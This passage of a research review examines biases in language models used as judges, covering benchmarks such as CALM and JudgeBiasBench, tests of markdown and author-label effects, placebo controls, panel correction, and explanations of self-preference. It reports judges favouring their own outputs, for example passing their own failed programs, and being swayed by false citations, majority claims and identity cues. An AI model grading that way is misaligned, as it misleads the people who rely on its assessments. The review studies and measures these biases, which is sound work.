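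A majority claim is harder to classify, because if 90% of people really preferred an answer, that would be some evidence of its quality. Following the claim is clearly an error only when the judge's task is to assess the answers independently.

The experimenter can have the judge compare the two versions side by side, score each one alone, or compare each with the same rival answer. The side-by-side comparison is the most sensitive, but the judge may return a tie because the content is the same, as with identical answers in tests of position bias. Comparing each version with a rival is closer to how evaluations work, because two models rarely produce the same text.

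### CALM, the early systematic version

*Justice or Prejudice?* turned this into an automated framework called CALM, which covers 12 biases. GPT-4o made the edits, and six models, including GPT-4o itself, acted as judges. Each judge gave two verdicts on the original prompt and one on the edited prompt. The repeated verdict on the original measures the judges' noise at the study's temperature of 0.7.

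The table gives the share of verdicts that changed. In the group identity test, the judge reads that an answer's author is, for example, homosexual. The irrelevant remark is about something like the author's taste in pasta.

| Judge | Same prompt again | False citation | Majority claim | Group identity | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9.4% | 33.8% | 31.2% | 32.1% | 28.7% |
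| GPT-4 Turbo | 14.4% | 15.4% | 36.2% | 14.5% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 21.3% | 20.9% | 18.6% | 21.0% |
| GLM-4 | 11.6% | 20.4% | 31.0% | 21.2% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 8.5% | 13.5% | 39.0% | 8.6% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2 72B | 9.6% | 22.1% | 29.0% | 17.4% | 21.5% |

False citations changed ChatGPT's verdicts 24 percentage points more often than repeating the judgment did, but GPT-4 Turbo's only one point more often. Claude 3.5 was little affected by most cues but followed majority claims more than any other judge did. The tests of citations, majority claims and identity used 150 pairs each, so their figures have standard errors of 2 to 4 points, and Claude's 5-point increase over a repeat for citations could be due to chance.

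The form of the citation also mattered. Web addresses affected the judges least, while invented books and quotations affected them more.

These figures don't include the direction of the changes, so a judge that rates answers lower for false citations can have the same score as one that rates them higher.

### A benchmark that separates bias from error

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, object that CALM mixes biases with plain mistakes. One of CALM's 12 biases is overlooking a logical error, which they attribute to a lack of knowledge or reasoning. Their own benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, also has 12 types but only counts responses to irrelevant features. It sorts them into four groups:

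- surface features of the answer: length, authority, attractive formatting, assertiveness, flattery, emotional tone and concrete detail
- context: majority claims, and a phrase between the answers that makes the second look like a revision of the first
- presentation: position
- identity: statements of the author's gender or race

The construction for surface features has four steps:

1. Sample 500 pairs of answers for each bias from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people marked the better answer.
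2. Have Gemini 2.0 Flash remove the cue from the better answer and add it to the worse one, changing as little else as possible.
3. Have Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the edited pair, and discard it if the verdict no longer matches the human one.
4. Compare each judge's verdicts on the original and edited pairs.

The main measure, the bias sensitivity rate, is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong after the edit. Zhou and colleagues tested 11 judges that write out verdicts and seven reward models, which return only a number. Some of their results:

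| Judge | Authority | Formatting | Majority claim | All cues | Fall in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.2% | 41.1% | 43.6% | 35.2% | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.9% | 22.4% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.6% | 17.6% | 15.1% | 11.8% | 4.9 |
| o4-mini | 5.6% | 13.7% | 8.8% | 12.3% | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 22.1% | 19.5% | 10.2% | 2.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6% | 20.4% | not tested | 11.4% | 1.5 |

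The last column is calculated from their counts of changed verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong on 384 of 4,504 pairs, but also from wrong to right on 291. Random variation alone would produce about equal numbers in both directions, so the sensitivity rate of 10.2% overstates how much the cues misled Claude. The fall in accuracy is a safer measure, although the effects of cues the judge favors and cues it penalizes can cancel out.

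The filter in the third step may have the opposite effect, making the benchmark understate biases that other models share with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It discards pairs whose quality changed, as intended, but also pairs in which the cue misled Gemini. Those pairs are probably the most likely to mislead other judges.

Accuracy on the original pairs does not reveal these weaknesses. The reward model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 was right on 83.1% of those pairs but had a sensitivity rate of 23.3%, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was right on 83.0% and had a sensitivity rate of 11.4%.

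When surface cues are added only to the worse answer, a judge trained on those pairs can learn to reject any answer that has a cue. Zhou and colleagues trained judges on data in which the added cues likewise favoured rejected answers. The training lowered the sensitivity rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 26.9% to 10.8%, but the trained judge was right on 77.4% of the edited pairs and only 72.1% of the original ones. It may have learned to reject answers with cues, or the filter may have left easier pairs. Adding the cue to the better answer would show which explanation is right, because a judge that had learned to ignore the cue would still choose that answer.

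### Markdown, with a control and a human reference

In Soumik's style test, the prose version of each answer is the control, and human readers supply the reference. On 50 pairs, shown in both orders, the score for favouring markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

These scores show that formatting affects the judges, but not that they overvalue it. Headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to use, and Soumik allows that the judges may be responding to a real advantage in readability. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time. On creative writing, Gemini scored 0.25, Claude scored 0.00, and GPT-4o leaned towards prose at −0.45. Each figure comes from 20 verdicts.

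He therefore asked two people which version of 30 pairs they would prefer to read and use. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. The judges could also call a tie, so a fairer comparison uses the share for markdown minus the share for prose:

| | Markdown | Prose | Markdown minus prose | Excess over the two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
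| Two people | 57% | 43% | 0.14 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Soumik compares only how often each judge chose markdown, which makes Llama look less biased than Claude. But Llama chose prose in just one of 30 pairs and called a tie in every other pair where it didn't choose markdown.

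The thirty pairs show that four of these judges favour markdown more than these two readers did. GPT-4o's excess over the readers was −0.01, but its 95% interval is roughly ±0.43, so thirty pairs are too few to show that it matches them.

Two annotators can't stand in for readers in general, and one of them was Soumik, who knew the purpose of the study. They chose markdown 63% and 50% of the time and agreed on 53% of the pairs, about what chance would give. With each annotator as one observation, the 95% interval for the average reader covers the whole range from 0% to 100%. In a larger study, having dozens of readers would matter more than adding pairs, but each topic would still need enough pairs to tell whether people also want markdown for mathematics and prose for stories.

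### When only the author's name changes

Chae and colleagues tested author labels on the lists of story ingredients from their study of self-preference. They matched selections by the judge and by other models, using the judge's own earlier scores, which it had given without knowing the source. The judge then scored each selection with a label that called it either the judge's own or the work of another language model. Half of the labels were false. The average scores on the 7-point scale were:

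| Who really made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Changing the label moved the score by about 0.43 points, while changing the real source moved it by almost nothing. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to those labelled as another model's. Compared with unlabelled selections, most judges raised their scores under the first label and lowered them under the second. GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease, and Claude Opus 4.7 showed only the increase.

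The tiny difference between the rows confirms only that the matching worked, which is how Chae and colleagues use it. It is not evidence against self-preference, because matching on the judge's own scores would remove any bias towards its selections that those scores already contained.

The difference between the columns measures how the judge responds to a label. The judge favours whatever is labelled as its own, even if another model made it. The difference doesn't measure whether the judge recognises its own text without a label. Most evaluations hide the author, so a judge that responds strongly to labels could still treat all unlabelled completions alike. The label effect matters most where the system reveals the author by design, as when a model reviews a draft from earlier in the same conversation. Leaving out the label would remove the effect.

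Chae and colleagues repeated the test with 90 research proposals by the ten models, after Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten them in a uniform style. On a 10-point scale, labeling a proposal with the judge's own name raised its overall score by 0.20 and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. The judge may therefore associate its own name with particular strengths and weaknesses, as well as favoring it overall.

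Labelling a text with a particular model's name would add the effect of that model's reputation. According to Chae and colleagues, a 2025 experiment by Saraf and colleagues found that the name Claude raised scores from three commercial judges and the name Gemini lowered them. Claude then appears to favour itself and Gemini to disfavour itself, even if neither judge's scores depend on whether the label names its own model.

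### Whether the cue or the edit moved the judge

The main objection to all of these tests is that an edit that adds a cue can also make the text better or worse, or disrupt the judgment in some other way. For example, opening an answer about square roots with "I am a woman" reveals the author's gender, but a judge may mark the answer down because that is a strange way to begin.

A placebo edit deals with disturbance. It changes the text in the same place and by about the same amount, but without the cue. For a false citation it could be a bracketed note of equal length that names no source. For markdown it could be a second prose version by the same rewriting model, and for an author label the words "a language model". The estimate is then

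effect of the cue = shift with the cue − shift with the placebo.

CALM's irrelevant remark about pasta is close to a placebo for the statement of group identity, because both go in the same part of the prompt, although the study doesn't use it as one. Four of the six judges changed more verdicts in response to the remark than to the identity statement, so most of the apparent bias against groups could be a response to any odd sentence. Claude 3.5 changed 39.0% of its verdicts in response to the majority claim and 12.2% in response to the remark, so the claim had an effect beyond that of an odd sentence. For GPT-4o the two figures are 20.9% and 21.0%, though the majority claim could still have moved its verdicts more consistently in one direction.

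Adding the cue to each answer in turn also helps separate the cue's pull from the disturbance of adding it. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of the original pairs, on 68% when the worse answer has the cue and on 84% when the better one does. The cue pulls the verdict toward the answer that has it by (84 − 68)/2 = 8 points, and the disturbance lowers accuracy by 80 − (84 + 68)/2 = 4 points. In CALM, adding emotion to the better answer usually made judges less accurate, and adding it to the worse answer usually made them more accurate, so the pull was mostly against emotional answers.

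Neither method detects a real change in quality. For that, people who don't know the purpose of the study should compare the two versions and say whether one is better. The interval for their preference should lie close to 50%, since a small study rarely finds a significant difference even if there is one. An interval of ±5 points takes about 384 independent verdicts, and Soumik had 60. Checking against an answer key, where one exists, can confirm that the edited answer is still correct, but not that it is equally clear.

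Another check is to vary the amount of the cue. If three false citations shift the judge's verdict more than one does, the citations are a more plausible cause than some accident of the editing. In CALM, the size of the claimed majority made little difference, which suggests that the judges responded to the presence of the claim rather than its strength.

But disturbance can also grow with the dose. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) added typing errors, slang spellings and missing punctuation to 3,822 responses at five strengths. Each response answered a question such as which of two tired employees lacked stamina, and the judges classified its stance as supporting one person, the other or neither, rather than grading its quality.

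When about 30% of the words had typing errors, Llama 3.1 8B changed 240 verdicts from neutral to one of the two people and 2 in the opposite direction. For GPT-5.4, the counts were 30 and 24. When every word long enough to alter had errors, Llama's counts rose to 403 and 8.

An edit with no intended cue can therefore move verdicts mostly in one direction, and more so at higher doses. Experimenters can't assume that the disturbance from editing averages out, so they should run the placebo at the same doses as the cue. The experiment doesn't show whether typing errors raise or lower quality scores, because its judges didn't give any. Ryu and colleagues also didn't have people check that the edits preserved the meaning, which is a particular concern at the highest dose.

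### Using the measured shifts to correct a panel

Counterfactual pairs can also improve a panel's scores. Judges may agree because they share a taste, a problem that CARE also faces. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) resolves this by adding cues to some completions and having the panel score both versions. Quality is the same in both, so subtracting one score from the other leaves the response to the cue plus noise.

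VoirDire, named after the questioning of potential jurors, works as follows:

1. For each pair, list the change in every judge's score. Call this list Δ.
2. Average the products ΔΔᵀ over all pairs to get a matrix G, which records how strongly each judge responds and which judges respond together.
3. Reduce the part of the scores that lies along those shared responses: new scores = x − α × Gx/λ. Here x is the list of the judges' scores for one completion, λ is the largest eigenvalue of G (the strength of the largest shared response), and α sets the amount of correction from 0 to 1.
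4. Choose weights for the judges that keep the differences between completions large and the response to the cues small.

Suppose headings raise the scores of judges 1 and 2 by one point but don't affect judge 3's. The panel scores a completion with headings at 4.5, 4.5 and 3, and a plain one at 4, 4 and 4, so both average 4. With α = 0.5, the correction halves what judges 1 and 2 have in common, which gives 2.25, 2.25 and 3 for the completion with headings and 2, 2 and 4 for the plain one. The plain completion now leads by 2.67 to 2.5, even before the method chooses new weights.

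In the example, the correction also halves any agreement between Judges 1 and 2 that comes from both recognising good work. Shin and Sala therefore choose the strength of the correction on a validation set. This tuning uses human labels, although creating the pairs does not.

The tests used panels of 11 or 20 small models on 12 datasets. On Yelp reviews, VoirDire's average error was 26.8% lower than that of the best existing method, CARE. On the other five datasets with numerical scores, its error was 2.5% to 4.9% lower than that of the best alternative. For preferences and yes-or-no labels, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points on RewardBench 2 and 5.0 on Chatbot Arena. It rose by less than 2 points on three other datasets and fell by 0.8 on CivilComments.

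Better accuracy doesn't prove that the method removed the intended biases. G contains the judges' random variation as well as their response to the cues, so VoirDire also gives less weight to judges that are merely erratic. Computing the same matrix from placebo edits would show how much of G is unrelated to the cues.

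## Whether self-preference is made up of other biases

Most judges see texts without their authors' names, so any self-preference they show must depend on the wording, length, layout and content of the text itself. Researchers disagree about how this happens. A judge might use these features to recognise a text as its own and reward it for that, or it might favour the same features in anybody's text.

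Three explanations make different predictions:

| What the judge favours | Another model's text gets the same bonus if | The judge's own text loses the bonus if |
|---|---|---|
| Text it recognises as its own | the judge mistakes it for its own | an edit makes it unrecognisable |
| Predictable wording | the judge finds its wording just as predictable | an edit makes the wording surprising |
| A certain length or style | it has that length or style | an edit changes the length or style |

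Self-preference is a separate bias only if the judge favors its own outputs because it recognizes them. Otherwise, the judge has a general preference for some feature that its own outputs happen to have. Length alone is unlikely to explain self-preference in the judges that Spiliopoulou and colleagues studied, because adding length to the regression hardly changed the estimates.

### Recognising its own text

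*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* was an early test of whether models can recognise their own writing. It used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which newer models have long since replaced. Each model summarised news articles, then saw pairs of summaries and was asked, in separate prompts, which one it had written and which one was better. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 couldn't tell its own from those of the two GPT models.

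The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After 500 training examples, both models were right more than 90% of the time, and their self-preference had risen roughly linearly with their recognition. As a check, the researchers also trained the models on unrelated tasks involving length, vowel counts and readability. The results fell on the same line, which the researchers count as support for the recognition account.

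The line could have a simpler cause, because both questions ask the model to choose between two summaries. A model trained to answer "which is yours?" may carry that answer over to "which is better?" even if it has no preference for its own work. A model trained to pick the longer summary might also do so for both questions, which would put it on the same line. The paper cautions that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes self-preference.

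More recent results suggest that self-preference does not come from judges recognising their own text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias. That alone is weak evidence against recognition, because a judge that can recognise its own text does not need the name. But the judges also favoured answers from their own model family about as much as their own, which they would not do if they rewarded only themselves. The paper therefore describes the bias as an affinity for a kind of text.

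In the story-ingredient experiment by Chae and colleagues, every model chose from the same 200 prewritten sentences, so the models' own wording played no part. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. But once the two judges with nearly constant ratings were excluded, the average self-preference was close to zero. Those judges did respond when a label said a selection was their own, so a judge's belief that it made a selection can change its score. They apparently didn't form that belief from the selections alone, or didn't act on it.

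### Predictable wording

A language model gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how surprising a text of n tokens is to the model, from the probabilities p it gave to the tokens that actually appear:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens each time. A model mostly writes tokens to which it gives a high probability, so its own texts tend to have low perplexity for it.

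Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges like low perplexity, whoever the author is. They first measured self-preference on pairs of chatbot answers with human votes:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer, when people did) − P(judge picks the other answer, when people did).

People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them, or 94.5%. They preferred the other answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 118 of them, or 42.4%. The difference between these agreement rates, 52.0 percentage points, was the largest among eight judges.

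An impartial judge could score just as high, for the same reason the early measure of verbosity bias could mislead. GPT-4's answers won 88% of the votes. Suppose they were truly better in 97% of the pairs, and that people and the judge each pick the better answer 90% of the time, with independent errors. The judge then agrees with 90% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 27% of the votes against it, because most of the votes against it are mistakes. The judge therefore scores 0.62 even though it has no self-preference.

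To test the role of perplexity, Wataoka and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. Four of six judges favoured the answer with lower perplexity, meaning the more predictable one, more strongly than people did. The researchers then compared how often each judge chose its own answers and other models' answers at the same perplexity difference. The rates were similar for four judges, so authorship seemed to have no effect beyond that of perplexity.

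The test left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because their perplexities were unavailable. The other six judges were all open models from 2023 or earlier. Only two of them, Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, had shown clear self-preference, and three had underrated their own answers. The result therefore explains self-preference in at most two old models. In additional tests, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured predictable wording more than people do, but those tests didn't compare the judges' own answers with others'.

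### What a control for wording removes

Even a perfect comparison at equal perplexity doesn't show that a judge is fair. An invented example with scores from 0 to 1 shows why:

| Author | Share of completions with predictable wording | Judge's score, predictable wording | Judge's score, surprising wording | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 80% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 30% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

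The judge puts its own completions 0.05 ahead. Among completions with equally predictable wording, it puts them level. Whether the control has removed a bias or an honest difference in quality depends on what predictable wording is worth, and the judge's scores can't show that. Human ratings can, if the judge passes on quality differences at full size:

| Worth of predictable wording, according to people | Human gap between own and other | Judge's excess favour | Excess after controlling for wording |
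|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

If people see no value in predictable wording, it is a mediator. The judge's outputs get an unearned 0.05 because of how they are written, and controlling for perplexity hides that advantage. If predictable wording is worth the full 0.10, perhaps because it is also clearer, it is a confounder that goes along with quality, and the control rightly removes it. The last column is zero in every row, so a null result at equal perplexity is consistent with all of these cases.

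A leaderboard's fairness depends on the excess favour, and the last column is useful only for repairing the judge. If the judge added 0.02 for recognising its own text, the excess in the top row would be 0.07, and the control would reduce it to 0.02 by removing the 0.05 due to wording. Researchers can estimate the excess before and after the control by fitting the regression with the reference score alone and then adding perplexity, though noise in the reference score affects both fits.

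### Own and other outputs at equal perplexity

Pombal and colleagues examined length, perplexity and recognition in newer models, using the self-preference ratio described above. GPT-5's ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench means that, as a judge, it marked as passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed (128 of 337), compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models' programs.

Across the twelve judges, the ratio ran from 0.83 to 20.15 on LiveCodeBench, from 0.71 to 1.54 on HealthBench, and from 0.98 to 1.47 on IFEval, where a program can check instructions such as "no commas". Some judges favoured themselves on one benchmark but not on another, such as Llama 4 Maverick (1.34 on LiveCodeBench and 0.71 on HealthBench) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.71 and 0.90). A judge that rewarded whatever it recognised as its own should favour itself more consistently, while a preference for a certain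 style could favour its own answers in one field and count against them in another. This is only a hint, because the ratio also depends on how hard the failures are to spot.

The results on the HealthBench criteria don't settle whether style causes self-preference. If it did, self-preference should be strongest on criteria about how well a response communicates. Pombal and colleagues fitted a regression across all the judges and found that whether a judge had written the response had no clear overall effect on the odds of a wrongly favourable verdict, partly because some judges favoured themselves while others underrated themselves. The effect of authorship did not differ clearly between criteria about communication quality and criteria about accuracy. It was more favourable for criteria tagged with the theme of communication than for untagged ones, but that estimate is very imprecise.

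Part of GPT-5's ratio probably comes from something other than self-preference. A majority vote of five judges from different families still passed GPT-5's failed tests 4.2 times as often as unrelated models' failed tests. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so other judges must have missed many of the same failures.

Pombal and colleagues then recalculated the ratio for parts of the data, pooling the judges:

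| Outputs included | IFEval | HealthBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter of the judge's own | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Longest quarter of the judge's own | 1.02 | 1.10 | 5.32 |
| The judge's own, recognised | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.88 |
| The judge's own, not recognised | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Own and others', lowest quarter of perplexity | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.48 |

Only the perplexity row applies the same limits to the judge's outputs and to everyone else's. If predictable wording explained all self-preference, the ratios in that row would be 1. The LiveCodeBench ratio is 1.48, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.61, so something else seems to contribute there. However, the row uses a wide band that covers a quarter of the data. Nearly all of a judge's own outputs fall in it, and they may still be more predictable than the others there. The row excludes GPT-5 and the Claude models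 because calculating perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities.

The length rows divide only the judge's own outputs. Self-preference looks much stronger for long programs, but Pombal and colleagues point out that long programs are harder to check regardless of who wrote them. Comparing the judge's own long programs with long programs by other models would show whether authorship matters at that length.

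The recognition rows have the same limitation. They also pool nine judges, and the judges that recognise their own programs most often may differ in other ways from those that rarely do. A better test would use programs by other models that the judge misidentifies as its own. If recognition causes self-preference, the judge should score those programs as leniently as its own.

### Disguising the author

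In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) edited the texts instead of sorting them. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave a short justification. Each then judged its own answer against other models' answers. The study focused on pairs where the judge's answer was wrong and the other was right. On these pairs, a judge's recognition of its own answer had a correlation of 0.63 with its preference for that answer.

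In the mildest edit, another model replaced two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised their own answers less often and chose their own wrong answers less often. The same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer. Thirty annotators compared 500 edited answers with the originals and found no difference in quality.

Self-recognition could explain this result, but a preference for predictable wording could explain it equally well. Replacing a word that a model chose makes the text less predictable for that model in particular. Mahbub and Feng took the idea for the edit from programs that use this effect to detect machine-written text.

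Their results for four additional judges fit recognition less well:

| Judge | Recognises its own, original | Recognises its own, edited | Right when its own answer is wrong, original | Right when its own answer is wrong, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3% | 7.1% | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0% | 65.9% | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 76.2% | 72.9% | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% | 42.8% | 60.6% | 63.9% |

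Mistral Small hardly ever recognised its own answers, yet it chose its own wrong answers about as often as GPT-oss-20B did, and the edit helped it most. Similarly, when another model restyled computer programs without changing what they did, Llama 3.3 70B's rate of correct verdicts between its own programs and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 23% to 55%, while its recognition of its own programs stayed near 14%. The program samples were small, but these cases suggest that an edit can reduce self-preference without reducing recognition.

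When its answers were disguised with synonyms, DeepSeek-V3 chose fewer of its own wrong answers, but its accuracy over all pairs fell by 2.8 points. It must therefore also have rejected more of its own correct answers.

In a stronger edit, Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. If wording or style drove self-preference, it should have almost disappeared, but recognition and self-preference both increased. They conclude that, with the difference in style gone, the judge chose the answer it agreed with.

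A fourth explanation, then, is that judges favour answers they agree with. A model that misread a passage when answering will probably misread it again when judging. This could also be why GPT-5 passes so many of its own failed programs, and why it is lenient towards those of its relative GPT-oss-120B, which may misunderstand the same problems. Awuni and colleagues cite a related finding that judges favour models functionally similar to themselves. Changing the wording cannot remove this bias, because a judge has to rely on what it believes to be correct.

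However, a model may make a justification it disagrees with less convincing when rewriting it, which could also explain the paraphrase result. The annotators' finding of equal quality applies to the synonym edits, not the paraphrases.

Mahbub and Feng also swapped the justifications to test whether agreement with an answer or familiar wording had more influence on the judge. The judge's wrong option now came with the competitor's reasoning, and the competitor's right option came with reasoning written by the judge. The three larger judges chose the right option more often than before, while the smaller ones tended to prefer the competitor's reasoning, now attached to their own wrong option. For the larger judges, their own writing could outweigh their original choice of answer. But they may also have chosen the right option more often because a strong model writes a better case for it.

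Agreement can't be the whole explanation either. When Roytburg and colleagues used only proxy completions with the same wrong answer as the judge's, so that both answers agreed with the judge equally, several large judges still had a positive excess. The evidence suggests that self-preference in blind judging is a mixture of effects. Agreement probably matters most where answers can be right or wrong, and wording also contributes. Nobody has yet shown that recognition adds anything once agreement and wording are held constant.

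### Whether biases go together across judges

If one underlying weakness produced several biases, judges with strong self-preference should also have strong position, verbosity or style bias. The evidence on this is thin. The five judges tested by Soumik have scores for verbosity and style on the same scale, and Norman and colleagues measured their position bias on another set of pairs. The correlations across the five judges, calculated from the figures given earlier, are:

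| Pair of biases | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Verbosity and style | 0.27 |
| Position and verbosity | 0.19 |
| Position and style | −0.03 |

With only five judges, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, so these figures can't establish whether the relation is strong or weak. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power would take about 29 judges, all tested on the same pairs. The biases don't always occur together. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were both close to neutral on padded answers, but Claude strongly favoured markdown and GPT-4o barely did.

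Self-preference can appear stronger in judges with weaker order effects, partly because a judge that nearly always picks the answer in the same position has little room to show self-preference. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, GPT-4 stood out for its self-preference but reversed its verdict on only 25% of pairs when their order was swapped, against 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2. Judges with similarly weak order effects can also differ widely in self-preference. By Yang and colleagues' figures, LongCat-Flash-Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the same winner after a swap on about 87% and 84% of pairs of equally good answers, yet one strongly favoured its own answers and the other strongly disfavoured them.

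A positive correlation could mislead too, because a judge that is poor at detecting quality will look more biased in every respect. Suppose two judges give the same bonus of 0.5 in log-odds to long answers, to markdown and to their own answers. One judge prefers the better answer by 2 in log-odds and the other by 0.5. When the better answer gets one of these bonuses, the first judge's probability of choosing it rises from 88% to 92%, and the second judge's from 62% to 73%. Measured in percentage points, all three biases are larger in the weaker judge, although the bonuses are identical. Comparisons across judges should therefore use log-odds or be limited to judges of similar accuracy.

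Looking inside the models is a more direct way to find a common cause. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied seven cues, including extra length, false citations, majority claims and labels such as "GPT-4:" before an answer, but not position or unlabelled self-preference. For three open models, the researchers recorded the judge's internal activations (the numbers a model computes at each layer) for an answer with and without a cue. The difference between the two sets of activations is a direction in the space of activations, and the researchers estimated a typical direction for each kind of cue.

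Adding such a direction to the activations for a clean answer reproduced the biased score. Subtracting it from the activations for an answer with the cue returned the score to near normal. A random direction of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect, so the directions influence the scores.

Xu and colleagues then replaced one bias's direction with another's. The substitute moved the scores 2 to 2.5 times less than the original direction but 2.8 to 4.5 times more than a random one, so the biases seem to be distinct but share part of their internal basis. However, the steering tests used cues that lower scores, and the directions came from answers whose scores the cues had changed strongly. Some of the overlap may therefore be a general signal for "give a lower score", which a judge would also need for answers that are actually bad. Steering with a direction taken from answers with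 real mistakes would show how much of the overlap comes from this signal.
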